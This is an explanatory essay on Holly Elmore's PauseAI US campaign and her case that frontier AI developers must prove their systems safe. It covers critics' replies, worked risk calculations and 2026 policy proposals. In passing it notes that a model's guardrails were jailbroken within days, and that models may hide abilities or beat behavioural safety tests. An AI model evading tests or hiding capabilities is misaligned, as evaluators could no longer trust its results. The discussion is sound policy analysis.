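# Holly Elmore's case that AI developers must prove their systems safe

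## Who Holly Elmore is and what she asks for

Holly Elmore is an American campaigner who wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. She founded and directs PauseAI US, a non-profit that lobbies and protests for an international treaty to impose the halt. Her central claim is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should have to show that their systems are safe before they build stronger ones. At present, the companies may keep building stronger systems, and anyone who wants to stop them has to show that the systems are dangerous.

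### From evolutionary biology to protest

Elmore earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard and later worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). She also spent years in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Elmore heard their arguments for about ten years without working on the problem herself. In *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview on the podcast The Inside View, she recalled that they wanted to keep the issue away from the public because ordinary people would not understand it, and anyone who raised it with politicians would sound crazy and lose all influence. That left technical work, mainly on alignment, which means building AI systems whose aims do not conflict with people's.

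Her view changed in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures.

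Within days, on 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In total, 69% were in favour, 13% were against, and 18% took neither side. YouGov told respondents in the question that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for the pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". *New survey*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed out that this wording may have raised support.

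Other polls from 2023 found smaller margins of support. In one of those compared by AI Impacts, a research group, Rethink Priorities (the think tank that had employed Elmore) found 51% in favour of a pause on AI research and 25% against, after respondents had read messages on both sides. A poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, found 49% for and 25% against a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research. Supporters still outnumbered opponents roughly two to one. But none of these questions described a worldwide halt with no end date, which Elmore went on to demand, so the polls are better evidence that the public was willing to listen than that a majority supported her policy.

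Elmore had been told that there was no willing public. She began campaigning in April 2023 and expected others in AI safety to do the same, but she found them unenthusiastic and did it herself. At her first protest, 25 people gathered at Meta's building in San Francisco to object to the company releasing its language models for anyone to download. Her next protest, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven around the world ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. She set up PauseAI US to do this work. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page, she says she felt a duty to protect "sentient creatures" and that the letter had made possible an approach nobody was trying.

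### PauseAI US and its namesake

PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI, which people often call PauseAI Global to distinguish them. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Goldman, it took its name from the same open letter, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest funder. PauseAI describes itself on its website as a network whose national organisations, including PauseAI US, run their own campaigns.

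Elmore's organisation forbids violence and lawbreaking. The two founders of Stop AI, a group that favours civil disobedience, had earlier been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" over the issue. Her own methods have moved further towards ordinary politics. In 2026 she left San Francisco for Washington, and explained why to Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of his interview series Doom Debates. She had expected PauseAI US to spend most of its effort protesting against the companies, but its main work had become helping voters talk to their elected representatives about AI, and she wanted to speak to those representatives herself.

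Later that year PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. In an email to supporters, which a LessWrong member posted under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI said that a movement should condemn harmful actions but not people's character. Elmore harshly criticises, by name, people who work for AI companies or defend them. Some readers of the email welcomed the break and said her manner had put them off joining. Others replied that actions are fair evidence of character. The two organisations disagreed about how to treat opponents, but both still want a treaty that pauses frontier AI.

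### What she means by a pause

In a September 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Elmore defined a pause as a global, indefinite moratorium on developing frontier models until it is safe to proceed. "Indefinite" here means without a fixed end date. She told The Inside View that she would stop campaigning for a pause if somebody solved the safety problem, but accepted that this might never happen. If fifty years of research brought no assurance of safety, she said, people might have to decide not to build this kind of technology at all.

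The halt would apply to systems more advanced than existing ones, particularly to training runs (the long computations that produce a model) that use significantly more resources than earlier runs. In *PauseAI US*, a volunteer listing on Points of Light, the organisation proposes regulating the chips that the most powerful AI needs, pausing training runs above a threshold of computing power, and cooperating internationally so that no company or country builds unsafe AI. Computing power is convenient to regulate because frontier training needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and few firms make them.

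Such a halt would not cover products already on the market, and neither did the 2023 letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the letter did not ask for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already in use. But the letter set its limit at GPT-4, while Elmore would set hers at whatever systems exist when a pause begins, so her limit rises each year without one. The summary from PauseAI US gives no figure for its computing power threshold. Elmore's 2023 post defends that sort of vagueness on the grounds that campaigners should tell legislators what the public wants a law to achieve, and legislatures have their own procedures for settling the text.

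Elmore wants a treaty to make the halt global, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation and ideally made through the United Nations. In its published proposal, PauseAI urges the United States to act early because nearly all the leading companies are there, but argues that no country or company will give up a competitive advantage for long while its rivals carry on. PauseAI US also works on smaller measures. Its call for volunteers, *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, lists federal and state safeguards alongside the treaty.

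Elmore wants the pause to end only when both a technical and a political condition are met. Her statement for the Future of Life Institute describes a treaty that holds until "representative oversight can be put in place" and development can continue safely. A laboratory would therefore not meet her terms just by finding a technical way to make AI obedient. She told Shapira that she sees no solution to alignment that does not start with governance, because a system able to do people great good could also do them great harm, and which it does depends only on how they govern it.

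How a pause ends matters more to Elmore's argument than how long it lasts. A six-month pause ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything about safety. Some of her critics prefer a conditional pause, which begins only when tests show that a model has reached a set level of dangerous ability. Elmore wants a pause that starts now and ends only when someone has shown that continuing development is safe. In her 2023 post, she calls shifting the burden of proof onto AI companies her "broad goal" and presents the pause as the best message for achieving it, though she also thinks a pause would be the best policy.

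### The terms of the argument

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. To separate the two in a simple model, suppose a regulator tolerates a risk of catastrophe of up to *t* from each new AI system, and treats a claim as proved once the evidence supports it with confidence *c*.

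- If critics carry the burden, training goes ahead unless they show, with confidence *c*, that the risk is above *t*.
- If the developer carries the burden, training waits until the developer shows, with confidence *c*, that the risk is below *t*.

The two rules give different answers only when the evidence is too weak for either side to reach *c*. Elmore believes this is true of the current evidence about frontier AI.

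The standard of proof is *c*, and people easily confuse it with *t*, the amount of risk they will accept. The Future of Life Institute letter called for safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the very high standard used in criminal trials. But its footnote cites as precedent a set of principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which say only that AI systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk". That phrase limits the risk but doesn't specify how sure anyone must be. Elmore's 2023 post asks companies in one place to prove that their product is safe and in another that it is "safe enough to develop", without specifying *c* or *t*.

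Two more terms, "threat model" and "P(doom)", come up whenever people argue with her. A threat model is an account of who or what would cause a harm, by what steps, and with what result. "A small group uses an AI system to design a new virus, releases it and kills millions" is the beginning of a threat model, while "AI could be dangerous" is too vague to be one. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nobody can check this degree of belief against a record of past cases, and two people who give the same figure may have different disasters or time spans in mind. Elmore put hers at 50 to 60% when Shapira asked, but said that she does not really think in such terms.

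Her position also resembles the precautionary principle, a family of rules from environmental law and policy for acting under uncertainty. *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas teaching page from Ethics Unwrapped, notes that the principle has no single accepted definition. The encyclopedia article *Precautionary Principle* quotes two relevant versions. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 conference convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network, goes further. It calls for precaution wherever an activity threatens health or the environment, and for the activity's "proponent", rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof.

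The Rio and Wingspread versions differ greatly. Rio removes one excuse for delay but does not settle who must prove what. Because it covers only cost-effective measures, a government could satisfy it by monitoring AI companies closely while they continued their work. Wingspread drops the cost test and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, a reversal that Ethics Unwrapped calls the most controversial part of the principle. Elmore needs something close to the Wingspread version, since a reader could accept everything in the Rio Declaration and still reject her pause.

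### The argument in four steps

This account reconstructs Elmore's case from her 2023 post, her interviews and the published statements of PauseAI US. The order and most of the wording are not hers.

1. There is good reason to think that frontier AI could be catastrophic, up to and including human extinction. Without this premise the argument would demand proof of safety from every new invention.
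2. Nobody can yet show that a given step, such as the next and larger training run, is safe. Elmore complained to The Inside View that companies build a more capable system first and test it afterwards, so they take the risk before they have the evidence.
3. Those who impose a risk on everyone owe the proof that it is acceptable. This is a moral premise, and it rejects the idea that developers may build whatever they like until somebody finds a compelling reason to stop them.
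4. So development stops until the proof exists. If the evidence remains inconclusive, the developers are the ones who must wait.

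## Why the burden of proof should fall on developers

### Elmore's grounds

Elmore's case depends heavily on the premise that whoever imposes a risk on everyone must prove that it is acceptable. She gave her reasons in *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, a podcast episode that the Future of Life Institute released on 29 February 2024. A company that trains a frontier model keeps the profits, but a catastrophe would harm people who have no stake in the company and never agreed to the risk. Economists call such harms externalities. Elmore thinks developers should have to prove safety to everyone their externalities affect, which means "the people of earth".

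Elmore also doubts that the companies' leaders can judge the risk on other people's behalf. Some of them say openly that AI could end in disaster, yet they keep building it. She attributes this to an unusual appetite for risk, and perhaps to a belief that AI will bring a kind of heaven that would justify any danger. She thinks most people would refuse that bargain if they understood it. The 2023 polls do not test this claim, because their questions were about a pause, not about what odds of disaster people would accept.

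In her 2023 post, Elmore objects that companies are allowed to proceed by default while regulators and voters are still trying to understand the latest systems. This default favours whoever moves fastest, since developers are least constrained when nobody outside understands what they have built. Elmore also gives tactical reasons. People dislike losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so a pause looks worse to anyone who already counts on more powerful AI. She expects that licensing and other strict rules would become politically easier if the public took a world without such AI as its starting point. These reasons may make for good campaigning, but they don't show that developers should bear the burden of proof.

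*Shifting the burden of proof*, a post by another AI safety writer, makes the same demand on more practical grounds. Some evaluators, the specialists who test models for dangerous abilities, treat a model as safe if they find nothing wrong with it. The post objects that tests may miss a great deal, particularly if a model has reasons to hide its abilities, and that developers have more money, expertise and access than any outside auditor.

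Who carries the burden of proof can decide whether a developer may go ahead with a model that has passed its safety test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 new models have a dangerous hidden trait, and that the best test catches half of those and never flags a harmless one. Then 50 dangerous models pass along with 900 harmless ones, so each model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the evaluators carry the burden, the developer may go ahead, but if the developer carries it and the regulator tolerates only a 1% chance, the developer has to wait for a test that catches at least 91 of the 100.

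### Technologies that nobody had to prove safe

One reader of Elmore's 2023 post asked why she called developers the "rightful place" for the burden. This critic wrote that the inventors of almost every technology in history were free to build first. Governments imposed controls after many people had used the product for a while and the harm had become visible, as happened with DDT, PCBs, leaded gasoline and asbestos. Food and medicine are recent exceptions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required proof of safety only since 1938. The critic thought a huge amount of innovation would never have happened if every earlier invention had faced that test.

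Another commenter replied that makers are best able to demonstrate safety, so letting them demand that others prove danger gives makers a bad incentive. For about half a century, Western countries have required makers to ensure that houses, bridges, consumer electronics and children's toys are safe, and most of these countries license engineers. The critic answered that those rules are based on decades of experience and were introduced only after people had seen harm. The commenter pointed out, however, that modern engineers are supposed to identify risks before they build, and that courts can hold a producer liable for ignoring a known danger even where no regulator exists.

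The critic is largely right about the history, but that history only weakly supports the rule. In each of the critic's four examples, society learned of the harm by suffering it and survived to write regulations. Learning this way works only if society can survive the first serious harm, and Elmore singles out frontier AI because its first serious harm may not be survivable.

Elmore herself answered by reposting an essay from that July, *The “technology” bucket error* (2023). A bucket error lumps different things together as if they were one. She argued that "technology" covers many different things, so the good record of past inventions can't be used to forecast what AI will do. A commenter on the essay defended the general rule that technological progress is good, provided that strong enough evidence can override it. The commenter compared this to how most people treat lying as wrong but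 accept that a particular lie might be justified.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote against a pause in the same forum debate, has another reason for leaving the burden on critics. In an April 2024 note in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he wrote that societies usually regulate technologies too much, and that he could hardly name one that is clearly underregulated today. If so, campaigns for more AI rules will probably lead governments to regulate AI more than they should. But he was generalising about technologies as a whole, so his argument does little to persuade someone who thinks frontier AI belongs in a small class with nuclear weapons.

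### Splitting the burden in two

A commenter compared the critic's position to demanding proof that transporting dragons differs from transporting cattle. The critic readily accepted the comparison, arguing that dragons are huge and breathe fire, which is evidence that they need special treatment, so whoever wanted special rules for dragons would have met the burden of proof.

Someone else in the discussion then proposed dividing the burden. People who worry about AI would first have to show that the technology could be dangerous in principle, which the commenter, citing surveys, thought they had already done. Each developer would then have to show that its particular system is safe in practice. The commenter compared this to nuclear technology, where a person who knows nothing about it has no reason to fear an abstract "power plant". But once scientists had made the theoretical case for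 danger, the commenter argued, governments and manufacturers should have had to show that the chance of an accident was low, even before Hiroshima or the first test explosion.

This version is easier to defend than the unqualified statement in Elmore's post because it gives a reason for demanding more of AI developers than of most past inventors. It also leaves a new technology unrestricted until somebody gives a good reason for concern. Elmore can accept that concession, since she believes the reasons exist, but she then has to say how much evidence of danger is enough. Surveys are weak evidence because they record what people believe about a risk, and a sceptic can fairly ask what the belief is based on. The critic in this exchange found most of the arguments too theoretical and preferred to regulate once concrete harms were clearer.

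The divided burden also fits licensing better than it fits a pause, as the critic noticed. An "FDA for new AIs" would require a company to show that one system is safe. Under a general pause, developers would seem to have to show that AI in the abstract can be safe. One commenter accepted that description of a pause and defended it, arguing that nobody writes a separate treaty for each nuclear bomb design and that today's enormous, poorly understood neural networks are dangerous as a class. Another thought the disagreement was mostly about words, because under any real pause a developer could bring its evidence to a regulator and ask to proceed, just as it would under a licensing system with a default of "no".

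But Elmore's terms are stricter than those of a licence, which lets a company go ahead once its own system passes. Her pause binds every company until both of her conditions are met, so a company with excellent evidence about its own model could still have to wait for everyone else. Someone who accepts the divided burden has good reason to support strict licensing, but would need a further argument to support her treaty.

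### Belrose's opposite presumption

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who also took part in the debate, put the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium instead. She wrote that they must make the case for one because governments don't pause most new technologies, and that they should advocate it only if the benefits clearly and significantly outweigh the drawbacks. Under this standard, development continues if the evidence is inconclusive.

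Belrose and Elmore both expect whoever departs from the normal state of affairs to justify it, but they disagree about whether the departure is heavy-handed government action, as Belrose thinks, or building something that might kill everyone, as Elmore does. Counting how often governments have banned technologies won't settle this, because very few technologies have posed a comparable threat. Belrose's claim that a pause would itself add to the risk of catastrophe is a stronger argument. If she is right, campaigners for a pause are also proposing to impose a danger on people who never agreed to it, and by Elmore's own principle they would have to offer some proof too.

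Part of the conflict comes from confusing the burden of proof in an argument with the burden of proof in a law. Elmore wants governments to change their policy, so under Belrose's presumption she has to give them reasons, like any campaigner. But the presumption doesn't determine what the law should say, so she can still propose one that requires developers to supply the evidence and wait if it is insufficient.

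### What would count as proof

If developers carry the burden of proof, they need to know what evidence would meet it. *Shifting the burden of proof* calls for evidence that a model is safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but acknowledges that nobody can yet say concretely what that evidence would be. It suggests one possibility, understanding a model's internal decision-making fully or almost fully, and says developers should have to devise the tests.

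In *Reframing the burden of proof*, a discussion of that proposal, one participant objected that anyone who wants to ban AI development should say so. Nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so a government that took the demand literally would have to refuse every application. Applying it less literally might be worse than useless. The government could accept a six-thousand-page document that only companies with large compliance departments can produce, or it could require proof of something narrow that has little to do with catastrophe, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur. The participant argued that a demand for proof makes sense where regulators already know that some designs are safe and want to check that a company has used one.

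Barnett made a related argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He saw no way to strictly prove that a new AI system is safe, because many people's main worry is that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. He therefore expected a temporary moratorium to continue by default, and cited Germany's experience in 2011 as an example of how moratoriums get extended.

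Elmore agrees with most of this, since she already accepts that advanced AI may never be safe. People ask her how she would end a pause. She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that it would be nice to know but nobody does, and that campaigners don't owe companies criteria for starting again. She said the companies owe the public "a reasonable guarantee of safety".

So the charge that her policy might amount to a ban does not refute Elmore, though it would be a problem for someone who wanted only a product test. Her refusal to supply criteria is harder to defend. Campaigners shouldn't have to write them, but somebody must, because a regulator with no criteria can only approve or refuse as it sees fit, and a developer that doesn't know what counts as success has no target for its safety research. If proof of safety is to be a real way out of a pause, governments will have to define it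 before or during the pause, and Elmore leaves that work undone.

How much developers must show depends on whether "proof" means certainty. One participant in the *Reframing the burden of proof* discussion preferred "burden of evidence" and guessed that in practice a company would report how hard it had tried to attack its own system and that it had found no problems. That standard is too lenient, because it would again let a system pass when testing finds no problems, the practice the original proposal set out to end.

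In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power use them. A safety case requires more than a clean test report, but it doesn't have to rule out every accident. It has to show that serious accidents are improbable enough, and the worse an accident would be, the less probable it must be. The philosopher Huw Price defends this rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), writing about aviation, AI and other hazards. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

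Taken strictly, the rule would be very hard for AI developers to meet. Suppose a regulator wanted the expected number of deaths from an AI catastrophe to be no higher than from the crash of an airliner carrying 300 people. A disaster that killed all eight billion people would have to be about 27 million times less likely than the crash. Aviation regulators can draw on long records of flights and component failures, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than any yet built. Research might one day supply a reasoned safety case, though not certainty. Requiring such a case now would probably still stop frontier development for a time.

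The kind of evidence developers must provide also matters. One participant in the same discussion quoted a warning that if regulators settled on testing a model's outward behaviour, passing the tests could come to mean "safe", and companies would lose their reason to look deeper. A deceptive model would try to beat the tests, so preventing deception during training may be easier than detecting it afterwards. The person who replied was less sure of that, but agreed that regulators should also accept arguments about how the developer trained the model.

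Participants also disagreed about which existing regulator to copy. One suggested aviation, because its regulators have a good reputation, while the FDA has sometimes kept safe and effective medicines from patients. Another replied that AI is more like medicine, where too much caution can lead to deaths, whereas in aviation it mostly costs money. Critics attack the FDA for approving drugs too slowly as well as too quickly. If powerful AI could cure diseases, a very high standard of proof would also harm people by delaying cures, and whoever sets the standard has to take that harm into account.

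### Consent as another way to end a pause

Elmore has also described a way to proceed without proof of safety. She told the podcast that she would prefer to exhaust every means of making AI safe before building it, even if that takes a century. If humanity then chose to take the risk in a truly representative worldwide vote, she would feel much better about going ahead. She presented this as her personal view, which she said not everyone had to share.

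The idea of a public vote on whether to accept the risk follows from Elmore's complaint that companies impose a danger on people who never agreed to it. If people do agree, much of that complaint no longer applies, even if the danger remains. A vote is harder to reconcile with her two conditions for ending a pause, because accepting a known risk would meet the political condition but not the technical one.

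The critic of her 2023 post had already attacked the idea of democratic approval, arguing that no technology they could think of had waited for it and that the public is often wrong about safety. In a survey of 20 countries, people in nearly every country were more likely to call genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite decades of study and a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. In Russia, 70% thought it was generally unsafe, as did 62% in Italy.

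That is a good reason not to let voters decide whether a system is safe. Elmore's vote would instead decide whether a risk that experts have studied is worth taking, and experts have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. The harder problem is that a majority can't consent for everyone. Those who voted no would still face the risk, as would children and people not yet born, and after extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. Elmore would require a long period of study first, which would make voters better informed, but the losing side would still not have agreed.

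### How far the proposals of 2026 go

In 2026, American policy moved part of the way towards putting the burden of proof on developers. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. Because the framework is voluntary, developers have no formal duty to prove that their models are safe.

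*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. None is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would shift the burden in the way that matters most to Elmore, because a company without approval would have to wait. But she wants proof before training, and the Act would require approval only before release. If a model could do serious damage inside the company that built it, approval at release would come too late to prevent it.

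The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would intervene earlier, during development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These powers could slow development, but they are weaker than a rule that development stops unless the developer shows it is safe, because officials would have to decide to use them. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

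OpenAI's leaders have proposed something closer in form to Elmore's demand. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer that could not produce this evidence would have to stop. Deciding which safeguards are adequate again raises the question of what standard of proof to use. The plan also relies on companies agreeing among themselves, and they could keep building between the limits. Elmore said in 2024 that she found voluntary safety agreements heartening, but that they were "definitely not enough" because they had no teeth.

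## Why uncertainty should count in favour of stopping

When the evidence about frontier AI's safety is inconclusive, Elmore's rule requires developers to wait, and everyone else goes without whatever benefits the next systems would have brought. She therefore needs a reason to think that stopping unnecessarily is a less serious mistake than continuing and causing a disaster.

### A mistake that people could correct

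Elmore argues that uncertainty favours stopping because people could recover from an unnecessary pause. Governments could lift it and companies could resume work a few years late, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. She told Shapira that she doesn't trust people who are reluctant to stop "the speeding train with no brakes", since a stopped train can start again and may still go somewhere good.

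Waiting is worth most if people learn something in the meantime, and Elmore expects that they would. She told The Inside View that safety research was a marginal field before 2017 and might do far better with the attention and money of a Manhattan Project. Belrose expects the opposite, arguing in 2023 that safety researchers need to test their ideas on the strongest models and that their mostly theoretical work before 2020 achieved little. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Elmore said that researchers don't yet understand even the smallest models, so they should start there. She added that if they can learn whether a model is safe only by building it, it may be too dangerous to build.

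That is a reason not to build, but it doesn't show that researchers would learn much during a pause. If Belrose is right, a pause on Elmore's terms would last a long time and might never end. Barnett thought there was a 10 to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through legal restrictions with no fixed end date. Some harms of waiting are permanent too, since nobody can bring back a person who died of a disease that AI would have cured. Elmore's contrast still holds in a weaker form, because a society that has paused for too long still exists and can reverse the decision.

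### Why ignorance is no comfort

The economist Tyler Cowen starts from the same uncertainty and concludes that society should go ahead. He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do and nobody can foresee what AI will do, so extinction is just one distant possibility among many. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander objects that Cowen moves from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". Alexander argues that if an alien starship a hundred miles long approached Earth, not knowing what it would do wouldn't reassure anyone.

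Even if killing everyone were only one of a hundred possible reasons for the starship's visit, the chance of death wouldn't have to be 1%, because the reasons needn't be equally likely. Alexander thinks past cases don't help either. None of a hundred major inventions killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent species wiped out the earlier human-like species it descended from, which suggests a risk near 100%.

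Alexander shows that ignorance is not evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger either. He recommends giving a 50% probability to any statement a person knows nothing about. Under that rule, someone who knew nothing about AI could give 50% to extinction, 50% to an age of plenty and 50% to no great change, which adds up to 150%. Alexander based his own 33% estimate for extinction on long thought about AI in particular. Elmore also needs some evidence that AI could be catastrophic before uncertainty can count in favour of stopping.

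### Her P(doom) and her reservations about it

In 2026 Elmore put her P(doom) at 50 to 60%, up from something like 20 to 40% when she began campaigning. She gave the earlier figure on the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2024, and it covered extinction and anything at least as bad. She gave about 15% to the danger never materialising, and a large share to society going badly in other ways.

Elmore told Shapira that the present risk is intolerable, but said this wasn't because she thought disaster more likely than not. Her figure of 50 to 60% implies that it is, but she doesn't really think in probabilities, so it seems best to treat the number as a rough measure of her alarm. Her argument doesn't depend on the risk being that high. She agreed when the podcast's host said that a 10% risk would justify a great deal of effort.

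Many people inside the industry would accept a risk of that size. In September 2026, a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew wide attention to the odds that leading AI researchers give for catastrophe. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes much more.

Elmore objects that people are living under the risk now, whether or not the disaster ever comes. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people on the road. But a rule against exposing anyone to any risk would also forbid sober driving. Elmore says the risk is "too high" and asks companies for a reasonable guarantee, so she presumably has some limit in mind, though she hasn't said what it is.

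### The dispute over Claude Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable, a version of its Mythos Preview model with guardrails meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Users got past them within days, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone. In all, the government forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

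Elmore and Shapira discussed the withdrawal while Fable was apparently still unavailable, probably in late June. Both were glad that the government had acted. Elsewhere, in *Why I'm Happy the Government Banned Fable*, Shapira said he badly wanted a government willing to act on AI. But he told Elmore that he understood why people objected. He said each past advance in AI had been a reckless gamble, but the gambles had succeeded and people should keep the gains. He compared progress to shuffleboard, where players score more the further they slide a disc but lose everything if it goes over the edge. He counted Fable among the gains because he expected it to help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. He would gladly have frozen AI at its March 2026 level, and he agreed with Elmore that each further step towards superintelligence is extremely reckless.

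Elmore answered that a person can play Russian roulette fifty times and survive, but it is still reckless to play again. She also denied that a few quiet days meant anyone had won the Fable gamble, because someone could still get past the model's guardrails and use it for a biological attack. She saw no reason why people who keep letting themselves go a little closer to the edge would ever turn around, and in her view they learn to do it "by turning around now".

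Elmore and Shapira were partly answering different questions. Past gains are a good reason to keep existing systems, but they don't justify building the next one, and Shapira didn't say that they did. Elmore's pause would leave existing products alone, so a person could keep all the gains so far and still support it. Her approval of Fable's withdrawal goes further than her pause, so she needed evidence about that particular model. She pointed to the failed guardrails and to Anthropic's own view that Mythos was too dangerous to release. She also told a story about an unnamed safety researcher who had stopped sleeping because he was working with Fable. These are grounds for caution, but they don't show that Fable was doing more harm than good.

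Shapira conceded the point about habit. He compared the government to someone who refuses a reckless drinker another drink, which is the responsible thing to do even if the drinker could have driven home safely.

### What fifty safe releases would show

Whether Russian roulette is a fair comparison depends on the odds. Nobody has measured the real odds, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose every new release carries the same risk of catastrophe, and the outcome of one release does not affect the next.

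| Risk of catastrophe per release | Chance that 50 releases in a row are safe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | about 60% |
| 5.8% | 5% |
| 16.7% (one in six) | 0.01% |

If each release carried a 1% risk, fifty safe releases in a row would still be more likely than not. Fifty safe releases rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks above about 6% per release. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take about 300 safe releases. So Elmore is right that a long safe record can be compatible with a risk most people would refuse.

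But fifty safe rounds would be strong evidence that the odds were better than in real Russian roulette. If players use a six-chamber revolver with one bullet and spin the cylinder before each turn, only about one in 9,000 survives fifty turns. Anyone who saw it happen should suspect that the gun wasn't loaded. Similarly, Shapira can fairly conclude from a safe record that the risk of past releases was well below one in six.

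The calculation probably fails for AI because the risk is unlikely to be constant when each generation of models can do more than the one before. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander imagines a patient who takes an experimental drug against a doctor's advice. The patient is fine after 100 milligrams, then 250, then 500. Each time, the doctor warns against going higher, and the patient finds the warnings more ridiculous, but then dies after taking 1,000 milligrams.

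A rising risk can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose the first release has a 0.02% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each later release is 10% riskier than the one before. There is about a 79% chance that the first fifty releases would all be safe, but only about an 8% chance that the next 25 would all be safe. If risk grows this way, Elmore could reasonably raise her P(doom) during years in which no catastrophe happened.

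The picture also makes her warnings harder to test. Alexander rightly argues that "this might be the time" doesn't count as a failed prediction when nothing happens, but such a warning applies equally to every release. A regulator deciding which release to refuse would need some idea of how fast the risk is rising. Elmore thinks nobody knows this, and she would refuse every release.

### When waiting pays

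Refusing every release is the right choice only if the pause does more good than harm. The comparison needs four quantities. Let *R* be the probability of catastrophe that a pause removes, *A* the probability of catastrophe that the pause itself adds, *L* the loss in a catastrophe, and *C* the cost of delay. Then waiting pays if

(*R* − *A*) × *L* > *C*.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, using invented figures, that advanced AI would prevent one death in ten and that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. Over a ten-year pause, 60 million people would die whom AI would have saved. To save more lives than it loses, the pause would have to lower the overall probability of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the reduction would have to exceed 3.75 points. Anyone who also counts the loss of future generations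 will accept a smaller reduction.

The condition doesn't include P(doom). A person could think P(doom) is 50% and still consider a pause useless, if they expected the same companies to build the same systems when it ended. Someone who thinks it is 5% could support a pause that would remove most of that risk. Elmore has good reason not to rest her case on her own estimate of P(doom), but she has to show that *R* is large.

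The size of the loss from extinction, *L*, doesn't settle whether to pause either. A larger *L* strengthens the case for a pause if the pause removes more risk than it adds, but weakens the case if the pause adds more than it removes. So uncertainty and irreversibility are not enough on their own to justify stopping.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem for precaution in general in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting, because both carry risks. People who find it helpful are usually looking at only one set of risks. Applied to AI, a rule against imposing unproven dangers would stop companies from training new models, but it would also stop governments from imposing a pause that might be dangerous. Sunstein does favour special precautions against catastrophe, but he wants governments to consider the costs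 of those precautions and the new risks they create.

### Lost benefits and other dangers

Some people have told Elmore that they oppose a pause because they don't want to die before AI can cure ageing. She said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that she doesn't share the feeling. She thinks it would be "pretty great" for everyone alive to live out a natural lifespan, and she compares rushing AI to building a shoddy rocket that explodes before it gets anyone to something better. She also expects that if a pause came early enough, researchers would probably find a safe way to build AI and people would get many of the benefits later.

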